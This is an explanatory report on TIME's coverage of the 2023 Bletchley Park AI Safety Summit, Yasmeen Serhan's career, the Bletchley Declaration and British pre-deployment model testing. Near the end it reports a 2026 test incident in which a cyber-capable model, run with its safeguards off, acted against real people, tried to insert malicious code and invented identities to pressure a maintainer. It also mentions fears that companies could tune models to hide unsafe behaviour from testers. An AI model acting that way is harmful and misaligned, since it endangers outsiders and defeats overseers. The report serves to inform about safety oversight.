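# TIME's coverage of the 2023 Bletchley Park AI Safety Summit and Yasmeen Serhan's part in it

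## What did Yasmeen Serhan and TIME report about the Bletchley Park summit?

The AI Safety Summit, the first of its kind, was an international meeting about the risks of the most advanced artificial intelligence. The British government, under Prime Minister Rishi Sunak, hosted it on 1 and 2 November 2023 at Bletchley Park, a former stately home near London that is now a museum. Codebreakers including Alan Turing worked there during the Second World War, using machines that were forerunners of the modern computer. Billy Perrigo (2023) reported that delegates from 27 governments attended, along with the heads of the leading AI companies, in *U.K.’s AI Safety Summit Ends With Limited, but Meaningful, Progress*, written for the American magazine TIME.

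No article by Yasmeen Serhan on the Bletchley Park summit has come to light, although she was covering foreign affairs from TIME's London bureau at the time. The four known TIME articles on the summit and the run-up to it are credited to Astha Rajvanshi, Billy Perrigo, Will Henshall and Anna Gordon. Serhan may still have written about it. TIME's author page for her, *Yasmeen Serhan*, lists only fifteen articles, all from between 18 September and 18 December 2024, so it would not show a piece from November 2023. It also omits a profile from September 2023 that is certainly hers. Her opinion of the summit is unknown.

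### Frontier AI and other terms

"Frontier AI" is the British government's term for highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day. The term excludes a program that only plays chess or only reads X-rays, however well it does so. A model can also drop out of the category when better ones appear. In November 2023 the standard was OpenAI's GPT-4, which Perrigo described as the most powerful language model then available to the public. He named OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic as the three leading frontier companies.

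Such a definition ranks models by ability and doesn't specify how dangerous they are. Mustafa Suleyman, a DeepMind co-founder then running the startup Inflection AI, told reporters at Bletchley that he saw no evidence of catastrophic harm from models of GPT-4's size. He also expected models ten, a hundred and a thousand times larger within three or four years, and thought the industry might have to consider a pause at some point. Part of the worry was existential risk, the risk of human extinction or an equally permanent catastrophe. Perrigo wrote that this had been a niche concern until ChatGPT made the new systems' abilities obvious to the wider public.

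Much of the summit's business turned on pre-deployment testing: safety tests that a government or other outside body runs on a model before the company releases it. How much such a tester can learn depends on what the company hands over. With API access, the tester sends questions to the model through the company's own interface and reads the answers, while the model stays on the company's machines. Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and whoever holds them can run the model and alter it, for instance by retraining it until its safeguards no longer work. Perrigo pointed out that Sunak had not said which of these governments would get. (His article treats weights and source code as one thing. They differ: programmers write the code, training produces the weights, and the code without the weights gives nobody a working model.)

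TIME's coverage also refers repeatedly to the Frontier AI Taskforce and the Bletchley Declaration. The British government set up the taskforce in 2023 to study advanced models. It became the AI Safety Institute, a permanent state body for testing them, which the government renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025. The declaration was a non-binding statement on AI risk released on the summit's first day. Perrigo reported that 28 countries and the European Union signed it. TIME reported 29 countries in an article the following day, which matches Perrigo's count only if the EU is counted as a country.

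### Serhan's career

Serhan is an American-British journalist from Los Altos, California. She studied international relations at the University of Southern California, where she was managing editor of the student newspaper. According to eMagazines' *Behind the Page* (2020), she was considering graduate school in Paris before a fellowship at The Atlantic led her into journalism instead. She started on its news desk in Washington and helped launch its London bureau in 2017, according to Roush's *Reuters hires Serhan as digital features editor* (2025). At the magazine, she wrote mainly about populism and nationalism, but also covered Brexit, protest movements and countries' competition for Covid vaccines.

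Her Atlantic pieces often compare one country's problems with another's experience. The American defence news site Defense One's archive of her articles, *Yasmeen Serhan*, includes one on what the United States could learn from policing abroad and another on Britain's choices after President Trump refused to deal with its ambassador. In the 2020 interview she said that she usually spent about two weeks on an article, with several interviews of half an hour to an hour each. She could also work much faster at TIME, where her explainer on the exploding pagers in Lebanon is dated 18 September 2024, one day after the first blasts.

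TIME describes Serhan as a foreign affairs writer who focuses mainly on where democracies are heading and the spread of authoritarian rule. Of the fifteen articles on her author page, fourteen are in the World section and one is in Politics, and more than half are about Israel, Gaza or Lebanon. TIME filed its November 2023 summit reports under Business, with a technology tag. The most likely reason she is absent from them is that another desk covered the summit, but this is a guess. The division between desks was not strict, since Anna Gordon, who shared the byline on one of the reports, also worked in the London bureau, and Serhan sometimes wrote about British politics.

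She was also a regular panellist on the British politics podcast "Oh God, What Now". In an episode about Sunak and his rivals, she remarked that Downing Street would have richer occupants than Buckingham Palace, a comment unrelated to AI that the producer, Podmasters, quotes in the episode notes.

In January 2025 Serhan moved to the news agency Reuters as digital features editor. USC Dornsife, her university's college of letters and sciences, lists AI among the subjects of the recurring series she now oversees, along with culture, sports and personal finance. AI is therefore part of her current job, which does not seem to have been the case in 2023. Serhan describes her work at both magazines as covering the "foreign affairs beat".

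### What she wrote about AI

Serhan's clearest piece of AI work from 2023 was a profile of Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's minister of digital affairs, published eight weeks before the summit. It appeared on 7 September in TIME's first list of the hundred most influential people in AI, which Sam Jacobs (2023) introduced in *How We Chose the TIME100 Most Influential People in AI*. The profiles then ran in the print issue of 9 October. TIME's *The 100 Most Influential People in AI 2023* (2023) gives a separate byline for each profile and credits Tang's to Serhan.

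Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs posted a transcript of her interview with Tang. She begins by asking how Tang entered politics and became a minister. The assignment was a natural one for a reporter on democracy. Perrigo wrote the profile on the same list that was most closely linked to the summit, that of Ian Hogarth, chair of the Frontier AI Taskforce.

Serhan's second credit from that issue is minor. A library catalogue lists her as one of eighteen writers of a single page in the 9 October edition (Perrigo, Campbell and colleagues, 2023). The page profiles Rumman Chowdhury, founder of the nonprofit Humane Intelligence, who had helped to organise a large public exercise in red teaming (trying to make an AI system misbehave to find its faults). Chowdhury had earlier led Twitter's machine-learning ethics team, until Elon Musk fired her.

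The catalogue credits eighteen people with a one-page profile, most probably because the credit for the whole list was attached to a single page. Even as a credit for the whole list, it is incomplete. It omits Gordon, whom TIME names as the author of the profile of Pelonomi Moiloa, who runs Lelapa AI. The entry confirms that Serhan worked on the issue, but it is not evidence that she wrote about Chowdhury or red teaming.

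The other known article, "Israel's Use of AI in Gaza Draws Scrutiny," appeared under Serhan's name on 18 December 2024, more than a year after Bletchley and shortly before she left for Reuters. In TIME's summary, experts share concerns that Israeli intelligence officers had reportedly raised about an inclination to defer to AI. An army's use of AI in war is a very different subject from testing a company's newest model before release. Neither this article nor the Tang profile is a basis for guessing what she thought of Sunak's summit.

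### TIME's four articles

Rajvanshi was the first to cover the summit, in June 2023, after Sunak announced it on a visit to Washington. Her article, which TIME's *Artificial Intelligence* page lists as "Sunak Wants U.K. to Be Key Player in Global AI Regulation", was about Britain's ambition and whether the country could achieve it. The Week's *Rishi Sunak’s gambit*, a digest of press comment, credits her with the news of the announcement, then reports doubts about whether a "midsize country" was the right referee for AI, a question at which Sunak "bristled". The same TIME page credits Perrigo with a story on OpenAI's lobbying to weaken the European Union's AI law, so a technology reporter covered at least part of European AI politics, the part of the subject closest to Serhan's own field.

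Perrigo's article of 2 November is the only one of the four filed from Bletchley, and it is the fullest. Its headline presents the summit's progress as limited but real. He pressed on how little detail there was in Sunak's announcement that companies would give governments early access to their models. He also talked to people who had no part in the deal-making, including protesters at the gate and delegates from civil society (charities, campaign groups, unions and research bodies outside government and business), some of whom were unhappy with how the summit had treated them.

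Perrigo also reported on rivalry between allies. On the summit's first day, the American vice president, Kamala Harris, announced in London that the United States would have an AI safety institute of its own, and Perrigo thought this threatened to overshadow the British claim to leadership. The British foreign secretary, James Cleverly, told him that the point was sharing and not "hoarding". The main discussions took place behind closed doors, so TIME's reporting on them relied on public statements and on participants who chose to talk.

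Will Henshall (2023), in *Elon Musk Tells Rishi Sunak AI Will Eliminate the Need for Jobs*, reported that Sunak returned to London the evening the summit closed and interviewed Musk on stage at Lancaster House. Musk predicted that "there will come a point where no job is needed", because AI would be able to do everything. Sunak was uncomfortable with that and replied that work gives people purpose. Musk thanked Sunak on stage and said the summit would go down in history, but Henshall noted that only hours earlier Musk had posted a cartoon mocking political leaders who professed to take AI risk seriously.

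Musk was also an interested party. Henshall noted that Musk had co-founded OpenAI, left it in 2018 and launched a competitor, xAI, in July 2023. The article is a good record of the conversation but has little on what the delegates had discussed over the previous two days.

The fourth article, Henshall and Gordon's *Why China’s Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant*, also appeared on 3 November 2023. References to it sometimes omit Gordon, but the byline has both names. It begins with the American commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, sharing a stage at the opening session with China's vice minister of science and technology, Wu Zhaohui. Two weeks earlier, Raimondo's department had tightened its ban on selling advanced AI chips to China. Henshall and Gordon ask whether two governments in that position can cooperate on safety at all.

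Bill Drexel, of the Center for a New American Security, a military affairs think tank in Washington, thought it unlikely. He saw signs of the quarrel in Wu's speech. Wu defended the open release of AI models, which benefits China and which some in the West had begun to abandon for fear of misuse. He also said that all nations have a right to develop and use AI, which Drexel took as a reference to the chip ban. Drexel said that anyone who saw the two powers coming together at Bletchley would "miss the forest for the trees".

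Robert Trager, of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, answered that the United States and the Soviet Union were enemies in 1968 and still agreed, in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. He thought states could act on one shared interest without repairing their whole relationship. Drexel replied that American diplomats had tried this with China on climate, space debris and biological risks, and felt that China kept putting its wider contest with the United States ahead of the common problem.

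They disagree about whether AI safety can be kept separate from the rest of the rivalry, and a two-day meeting was unlikely to settle that. Drexel did see one route to cooperation. If China's leaders decided that the chip ban had made it impossible to keep up, they might favour strict international safety rules to slow the Americans down. Trager doubted that export restrictions would be enough in the long run.

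Henshall and Gordon also reported that several Chinese academics, including the computer scientist Andrew Yao, had co-signed a paper a week before the summit calling for tighter regulation of advanced AI. Drexel suspected that officials had cleared it beforehand. He said that could reflect real concern in Beijing or a wish to buy time for China's own development. The article includes no Chinese response to this reading. Its four experts are from American and British institutions, and it quotes Wu only from his speech.

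## Why did Sunak call the summit, and who came?

In March 2023 the Sunak government's plan for AI was mainly about economic growth. Michelle Donelan, the science and technology secretary, wrote in the foreword to that month's white paper on AI regulation that Britain, having left the European Union, was free to make rules that would turn it into an "AI superpower". The white paper called specific regulation of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT, "premature". According to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI regulation, the government also announced £100 million for a taskforce on these models. Safety was one of its purposes from the start, but the government also wanted Britain to have its own capability and to get the models into wide use.

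On 24 May Sunak met the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street. Their joint statement, the UK Government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), lists the risks they discussed, from disinformation and national security to "existential threats", but doesn't mention a summit. *From Turing to Tomorrow*, relying on a 2024 press report, says the three executives argued that month that Britain could lead one, an idea a House of Lords committee had raised in 2018. If that is right, the companies whose models the summit was about helped bring it about.

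Six days after the meeting, the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, released a one-sentence statement saying that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The same three chief executives signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton, a British pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, who had just left Google so he could talk freely about the risks.

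Sunak announced the summit on 7 June, during his visit to Washington. The UK Government's press release, *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*, refers to the experts' warning from the week before and to work with "likeminded allies". It also advertises Britain as a place to do business. It includes welcoming statements from the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic, announces that the American data company Palantir would base its European AI work in the country, and claims that leaving the EU let Britain act faster.

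When reporters on the plane asked Sunak whether his plans for Britain's role were realistic, he replied that "this midsized country happens to be a global leader" in AI, according to Michigan Public's *In his 1st White House visit, Rishi Sunak talks Ukraine, AI* (2023). Mujtaba Rahman of the Eurasia Group, a risk consultancy, saw "something of a scramble" for influence and thought gaining it would be very hard. American and EU officials had met without Britain in Sweden the month before to discuss AI rules. BNN Bloomberg reported that Sunak hoped for a global AI watchdog in London and cited his meeting with the three chief executives as evidence that he was already leading.

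Five days later he opened London Tech Week, an industry conference. In *PM London Tech Week speech*, Sunak (2023) said he wanted Britain to be both the intellectual and the "geographical home" of global AI safety regulation, and compared the coming summit to the UN's climate conferences. He also announced that the three companies had promised the government early or priority access to their models. Most of the speech was a sales pitch to founders and investors, covering tax, visas and stock market listing rules. He told them they could trust his government to understand what they were trying to do.

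Sunak's government also turned the taskforce towards safety and put Ian Hogarth in charge. Hogarth, a technology investor, had signed an open letter in March calling for a six-month pause in training models larger than GPT-4. By October Sunak was describing the taskforce's £100 million as more than any other country had spent on AI safety, although the government had first announced the money partly to promote the use of AI.

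### Sunak's argument

Sunak made his fullest case on 26 October at the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (Sunak, 2023), he warned that AI could make chemical and biological weapons easier to build. He said terrorists could use it to do more damage, and criminals could use it for cyber-attacks, disinformation, fraud and child sexual abuse. Finally, he said that in the "most unlikely but extreme" cases, humanity could lose control of AI completely, through the kind of system some people call superintelligence.

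Sunak quoted the extinction statement in full but gave no probability. He said the risk was not something people needed to lose sleep over "right now" and that some experts thought it would never happen. He argued for acting anyway because the consequences would be so serious and because many of the biggest developers were themselves giving the warning. He thus took the companies' word about danger but, later in the same speech, refused to take their word about safety. There is some reason to treat the two claims differently, since a company usually has more to gain from playing down its product's dangers than from advertising them.

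Sunak argued that the only people testing AI models were the organisations building them, and that they should not be "marking their own homework". He said these organisations didn't always understand what their models might become able to do, and that competition pushed them to build the best model fastest. He added that only governments could properly assess risks to national security, presumably because they hold the secret intelligence needed to do so. He announced the AI Safety Institute to address these problems.

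Sunak said he would not "rush to regulate", both because he had a general presumption in favour of innovation and because nobody could write sensible laws for something "we don't yet fully understand". A few years of government testing should remove the second objection and strengthen the case for legislation, but the presumption in favour of innovation could apply indefinitely. Sunak did not say which reason mattered more to him, or what would happen if the new institute found a model dangerous and its maker still wanted to release it.

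His two aims conflict in that gap. Sunak denied this, saying that "the future of AI is safe AI" and that leading on safety would bring Britain more jobs and investment. It might, if companies value a competent tester and a government that understands them. But a country competing for AI companies' offices has a reason to avoid imposing duties on them, and Donelan's white paper had already warned that early action on foundation models could stifle innovation. Voluntary testing let Sunak take the risk seriously without requiring anything the companies had not agreed to.

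### What the summit covered

The UK Government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), an introduction to the event first published on 25 September, sets out the official scope. It defines AI safety broadly, as preventing and reducing harms of any kind from AI, whether physical, psychological or economic, but the summit addressed only a small part of that.

The government chose two categories of risk. The first was misuse, such as a criminal or terrorist using a model to help with a biological attack or cyber-attack, or to interfere with critical systems. The second was loss of control, meaning risks from advanced systems whose behaviour might not match human values and intentions. Both mainly concerned Frontier AI. Narrow AI, which performs one specific task, was included only where it might have similarly dangerous capabilities, as a system built purely for biological design might. The government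 said it included such systems because nobody could know how general the riskiest future systems would be, and because a general model might use narrow ones as tools.

The summit's main focus did not include misinformation, bias and discrimination, or mass automation. The government said it did not mean to minimise them, but thought that existing bodies such as the OECD and the Council of Europe, together with each country's own policies, could deal with them better. Many people outside government disagreed with that choice, and Sunak did not keep to it strictly. He promised that the AI Safety Institute would examine bias and misinformation as well as the extreme risks, and in his closing speech he said the delegates had discussed both.

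The summit had five objectives:

- a shared understanding of the risks of Frontier AI and of the need to act
- a process for continuing international collaboration
- measures that individual organisations should take to make Frontier AI safer
- areas for joint research, including ways to evaluate what models can do
- a demonstration of how safe development would let people use AI for good around the world

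None of these required a country to pass a law. The first was the easiest to achieve, and officials had done much of the work on it before the summit. Milligan and Deutsch (2023), in *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable*, reported on a draft of the joint statement dated 16 October. The draft included a warning of "significant, even catastrophic, harm", deliberate or unintentional, from the most dangerous capabilities of these models, with particular concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology. It also included the possibility that AI systems "may seek to increase their own influence and reduce human control", which is strong language for a diplomatic text.

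The draft closely followed the British scope, including its partial coverage of narrow AI. The European Commission wanted any agreed approach to fit the EU's own AI legislation. Officials hoped to settle the wording by 25 October, a week before the summit and a day before Sunak told the Royal Society that he would "push hard" for such a statement. That left mostly the signing for Bletchley, along with whatever Sunak could get from the companies.

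### Who came

Eleven days before the summit opened, few national leaders had signed up. Bloomberg's *Sunak’s AI Guest List Risks Falling Short as Leaders Hold Back* (2023) reported that Joe Biden, Olaf Scholz of Germany and Justin Trudeau of Canada would not attend, and that Emmanuel Macron of France and Fumio Kishida of Japan were undecided. Macron and Kishida did not travel to Bletchley. Giorgia Meloni of Italy was the only leader from the G7 group of rich democracies, besides Sunak, who had signed up at that point, and she came. Israel's Benjamin Netanyahu had planned to attend until the war in Gaza made it unlikely. The war also put the visit of Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, in doubt, but she did attend.

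The Irish News (2023) reported that Downing Street had to deny that other leaders were snubbing Sunak. Biden sent Kamala Harris, who attended only the second day. Anand Menon, who directs the research group UK in a Changing Europe, told Bloomberg that the summit was about Sunak "appearing as a world leader", so "it does matter who turns up". He expected the real global approach to come from meetings between the United States and the EU, because Britain's market was too small to give it that much influence.

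The absences probably hurt Sunak's standing more than they hurt the agreement. Every invited country was sending someone senior, including industry minister François-Philippe Champagne for Canada and digital minister Volker Wissing for Germany. The countries' officials had also been negotiating the text for weeks.

The UK Government published a guest list of 27 governments besides its own, 7 international organisations, including the United Nations, 46 universities, research bodies and campaign groups, and 40 companies and industry bodies. The list has 120 names, although the planned limit was about 100 participants, and it doesn't include individuals. In his closing speech, Sunak said that the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, supported a proposed scientific panel on AI.

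Half of the 40 industry organisations had their headquarters in the United States, according to UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023). The American ones included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI. The British-based ones included Google DeepMind and the chip designer Arm. The French startup Mistral and the Chinese companies Alibaba and Tencent also had places. Sam Altman of OpenAI had not confirmed by late October but came, as did Musk. Industry attendance mattered most at a meeting about the most advanced models because it included the people who decided when to release them.

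Donelan hosted the first day of the summit for the whole group. On the second day, Sunak chaired a much smaller meeting of selected governments and companies.

### China's invitation

The June announcement had referred to like-minded allies, so China was an awkward guest. Relations were poor after several security rows, including the arrest of a parliamentary researcher under the Official Secrets Act, as AJ Bell's *China invited to Rishi Sunak’s AI summit despite Westminster spy row* recounts. Much of the opposition came from Sunak's own party. Liz Truss, his predecessor, wrote to him in the last week of October asking him to withdraw the invitation.

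Truss argued that Beijing saw AI "as a means of state control and a tool for national security", as quoted in *UK insists on inviting China to AI get-together*. She noted that Britain had decided in 2020 to remove equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei from its 5G networks, partly because of such concerns. She also wrote that "no reasonable person expects China to abide by anything agreed" at the summit, according to HuffPost's *Liz Truss Savages Rishi Sunak For Inviting China To Artificial Intelligence Summit*.

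In his Royal Society speech, Sunak defended inviting China by saying that there could be "no serious strategy for AI" without at least trying to engage all the leading AI powers. *From Turing to Tomorrow* records that his team thought any agreement would mean far less without China, but was not sure that China would accept the invitation. Sunak (2023) was less guarded after the declaration was signed, saying in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* that some people had opposed inviting China and others had thought an agreement with it impossible, and that "both were wrong".

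Truss's point about compliance is weaker than it seems, because the declaration was non-binding and committed China to very little. Her point about state control is harder to dismiss, and the summit was not designed to address it. The official introduction mentions combating misuse "by non-state actors", which leaves out governments that use AI against their own people.

Henshall and Gordon covered China's invitation in TIME. Sihao Huang, an Oxford researcher, told them that China was doing leading work in computer vision and using it for surveillance at home, "perhaps somewhat counter" to values it had endorsed elsewhere. Jeffrey Ding of George Washington University still thought the invitation "so important", because China and the United States were the two major players in developing some of these models. This was partly a judgement about the future, since Ding said that Baidu's ErnieBot,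 a Chinese rival to ChatGPT, was then sometimes worse even in Chinese, but that Chinese companies were investing heavily to catch up. Trager, whose comparison with nuclear arms control also appears in the article, saw the summits as a useful addition to the G7 and direct talks between the two countries.

China sent a vice minister, Wu Zhaohui. Besides the remarks Drexel picked out, Wu offered more dialogue on safety in his opening speech and said China would help build an international framework for governing AI, as Coulter, Sandle and James reported for Reuters from an official translation. He also called for a testing and assessment system, according to RTHK's *Humans must control AI, minister tells global summit* (2023).

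China did not join the next day's agreement on testing between governments and companies. Britain did not list China among the "like-minded" participants in the second-day meeting, and Wu was missing from the official handshakes and the group photograph. His ministry said on the Friday that he had been in the room, The Japan Times (2023) reported. Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister, had said on the first day that some sessions were for like-minded countries and that "it might not be appropriate for China to join". Protocol may also explain Wu's treatment, since he was junior to the others at the table. The Chinese ministry declined to say why it had not backed the testing agreement, according to Kontan's *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting*.

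## What did the summit agree, and what became of its promises?

Everything the governments and companies agreed at Bletchley was voluntary. The Bletchley Declaration had the most signatories, but the less formal promises about testing had more practical effect.

### The Bletchley Declaration

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, begins with what AI could do for health, education and the climate. It then lists familiar concerns, such as fairness, privacy and bias, and calls them all critically important. It turns to frontier AI only after these, using the British definition.

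The Bletchley Declaration identifies misuse and loss of control as the main dangers, the same two that the British government had chosen for the summit. Like the draft of 16 October, it expresses most concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology and warns of catastrophic harm. It adds that frontier AI models could make disinformation worse. It omits the draft's sentence about AI systems trying to gain influence at humans' expense.

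The signatories assign a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety to developers of unusually powerful and potentially harmful systems, and name testing as one way to meet it. But no company signed the declaration, and the governments only "encourage" developers to be open about how they plan to measure and limit dangerous capabilities. The declaration sets no test that a model has to pass and creates no regulator or penalty. It uses the word "appropriate" nine times, often where a stricter text would impose a duty.

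The countries agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop policies in response, accepting that their approaches "may differ based on national circumstances". A country could therefore have strict AI laws or none and still comply. The countries also resolved to support an international network of safety research. The only date in the text was 2024, when they hoped to meet again, and they did. GZERO Media (2023), a Eurasia Group news outlet, called the declaration more a statement of intent "than anything with teeth", and nothing in the declaration's wording contradicts that.

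The published counts of 27, 28 and 29 are compatible. The official list has 29 names, made up of 28 countries and the EU, and the count of 27 leaves out the EU and Britain, the host. A note at the end of the declaration says that "countries" includes international organisations, which may be why Henshall and Gordon counted 29. New Zealand joined on 23 October 2024, so the total is now 29 countries and the EU.

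### The promise of testing before release

In his closing speech on 2 November, Sunak announced a "landmark agreement" between like-minded governments and AI companies to test new models together before release. He also welcomed the companies' agreement to "deepen the privileged access" that Britain already had. That access began with the three companies' promise of "early or priority access", which Sunak had announced in June.

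The June wording was loose, since a company could give a government "priority" access to a model that was already on sale. The November agreement was clearer about timing and had many more participants. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries and the EU, along with ten companies, counting Google and Google DeepMind separately. The participants acknowledged that testing should take place before and after release and cover risks to national security, public safety and society.

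The agreement was much vaguer about access. It does not commit any company to handing over a model. Developers accept a responsibility to test their own systems, while governments "plan to" build up their testing ability, work towards shared methods and exchange results where they can do so safely. Axios' *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* (2023) correctly called it non-binding. In a press release, the UK government presented it as a move away from leaving safety decisions solely to the companies. That describes the principle fairly, but the companies kept control of what testers would see.

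In a clause that later proved important, governments recognised that they had an increasing role in ensuring outside evaluation of frontier models "developed within their countries". Most such models were American, so the clause gave Washington a stronger claim than London to oversee them. The agreement preserved other governments' right to protect their citizens from models in use on their territory, but it gave them no way to obtain a model before it was in use there.

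This is why it mattered whether governments would receive model weights or only API access. A government with the weights could run a model on its own secure computers, ask it about classified weapons information and examine its inner workings. With API access, the company's staff might watch the tests, and some researchers feared that the company could then adjust its model to hide unsafe behaviour. Perrigo asked at the time which kind of access governments would get, and noted that Sunak had not explained how the new agreement differed from June's, "if at all".

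Britain had probably already lost the argument over access to model weights by the time Perrigo raised the question. He reported in TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) that British officials had asked for full access to the weights in the weeks after the June announcement. The companies refused because the weights were their most valuable property, and giving them to one government would invite requests from others, democratic or not. The officials dropped the demand when they realized that a chat interface would be enough for their planned tests, and privately conceded that they should never have made it.

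The two sides then compromised. The companies would not log the tests or require individual testers to identify themselves, and the testers would not enter classified information. Testers could ask about a harmless virus instead of a dangerous one, because a model that gives expert help with the harmless one can probably help with the dangerous one too. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, told Perrigo that such tests could not rule out every risk with confidence and that some experiments were possible only inside the companies. He said the institute would ask for weights again if it needed them.

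### The access Britain got

In May 2024 it was unclear whether Britain was getting access to any unreleased models. Computer Weekly reported that the House of Commons science committee was "concerned" by suggestions that Britain was not, and had asked the government to say which models the institute had tested. According to the committee's announcement on Wired-Gov, the problem involved only some developers. That month the AI Security Institute (2024), then called the AI Safety Institute, published test results for five models, all already in public use.

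The committee's concern was at least partly mistaken. Three people with knowledge of the matter later told Perrigo that the institute had tested Google's Gemini Ultra before its release in February 2024. By January 2025 the institute had tested 16 models, at least three of them (Gemini Ultra, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet) before release. So the voluntary promise did lead to some pre-release testing, though it was hardly routine.

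Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and shared it with the institute only afterwards, Harry Booth reported in TIME that August. Sixty British parliamentarians accused the company in an open letter of violating its safety commitments. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) also covered the letter.

Their complaint was mainly about a later pledge, made at the Seoul summit, to report publicly on safety tests and explain any part government institutes played in them. Google took 22 days after releasing the model to publish its first safety information and over a month to publish the details, and even then did not say whether the British institute was involved. A Google executive called the release "experimental", although Google had already given the model to all its free users. The company said it was keeping its commitments. Even if Google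 kept the Seoul pledge, the British test came too late to count as pre-deployment testing.

By 2026 the institute could test models unavailable to most people. In May it reported on a newer version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which the company considered too powerful for general release. The tests used cyber ranges, simulated computer networks in which an AI agent must carry out an attack. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that the model completed one range in six of ten attempts and another in three of ten. No model had completed the second range before.

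As a trusted tester, the institute could also switch off the filters that normally stop a model from helping with cyber-attacks, to measure what it could do without them. In July 2026 it ran seven models this way on two cyber ranges, with open internet access, and some of the agents acted against real people and organisations. The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 such actions in 10 of the 122 runs, 17 of them by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

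In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to pressure a maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. The institute's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped the runs within about an hour. The institute has found no resulting harm outside the test, but admits that harm was sometimes only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

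Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) confirms that the model was deliberately run without its cyber safeguards and with internet access. The institute also acknowledges that some task instructions were faulty and that it does not know when the agent understood that its actions were real. The exercise was meant to compare an old cyber range with a new one, so it provides little evidence about whether companies were handing over models before release. It does show that Britain had obtained much more access than an ordinary customer has, although it had not won its argument over weights. It also shows that a safety tester can put outsiders at risk.

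### The British and American institutes

The British institute succeeded the Frontier AI Taskforce, which the government had modelled on its Covid vaccine unit. At its launch the institute already had partnerships with the new American institute and with Singapore, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. Perrigo reported in TIME that its public funding was about ten times the American institute's budget. It also hired well-known researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

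The institute's record since then is good, as far as outsiders can judge. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities through pre-deployment testing. Several other national institutes use Inspect, its free software for running tests. But as of early 2025, it often didn't publish its results or say whether companies had acted on them, citing security and intellectual property. That makes it hard to know how much safer its work has made the models.

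When the government renamed the institute on 14 February 2025, ministers said it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyber-attacks and crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. This narrowed its work, since Sunak had promised in 2023 that it would examine bias as well as the extreme risks.

The Bletchley arrangement also barely covers open-weight models, a growing part of the field. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can reliably recall the model. The AI Security Institute found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Both models are Chinese, and neither China nor any Chinese company joined the 2023 testing agreement.

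The American measures announced that week initially looked stronger. President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 required companies to tell the government when they were training potentially dangerous models and to share their safety test results. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that gives presidents certain powers over industry. GZERO Media noted that many leading companies had already agreed to similar disclosures, which the order made compulsory.

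The US AI Safety Institute, which Kamala Harris announced two days later, was to write guidelines for evaluating models and advise regulators on matters such as labelling AI-generated material. Anand Menon called the timing "insensitive" to Sunak in Bloomberg's *Rishi Sunak Finds US Reluctant to Give Ground on AI Safety* (2023). A British official replied that Washington had given notice of the institute months earlier and that the two sides had planned to have the announcement coincide with the summit. James Cleverly went further when he told Perrigo, "It's not exclusive, it's inclusive," and said that this was about sharing.

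For a while events supported him. The two institutes tested models together, and in August 2024 the American one signed its own agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to their models before release. But Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, 20 January 2025. That ended the compulsory American rules after less than fifteen months, while Britain's voluntary arrangement continued. In June his administration renamed the US institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, dropping "safety" from the title.

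In September 2026 the White House asked the leading American companies to withhold new models from the British institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Access resumed after 17 days, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) called the reversal a big win for Britain. It was, but the episode also showed that the sharing Cleverly described depended on American consent, since British law gave the institute no power to require it.

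Before winning the 2024 election, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models. More than two years later, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) found that Britain still had no legislative framework for frontier AI. The committee of MPs identified ten gaps, including the lack of legal powers to obtain models, require incident reports or halt a release. It praised the institute's work but warned that voluntary cooperation did not guarantee access before release, or action when the institute and a company disagreed about safety.

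### Bengio's scientific report

The summit also commissioned a report on the capabilities and risks of Frontier AI, chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Sunak compared the report to the work of the UN's climate panel. The UK government's *“State of the Science” Report* (2023) limits the commissioned report to summarising the best existing research and identifying priorities for more, without making policy recommendations. Britain would provide the staff, and an advisory panel would include representatives of the countries at the summit and other partners. Mexico is on the list of countries supporting the report but not on the declaration's list.

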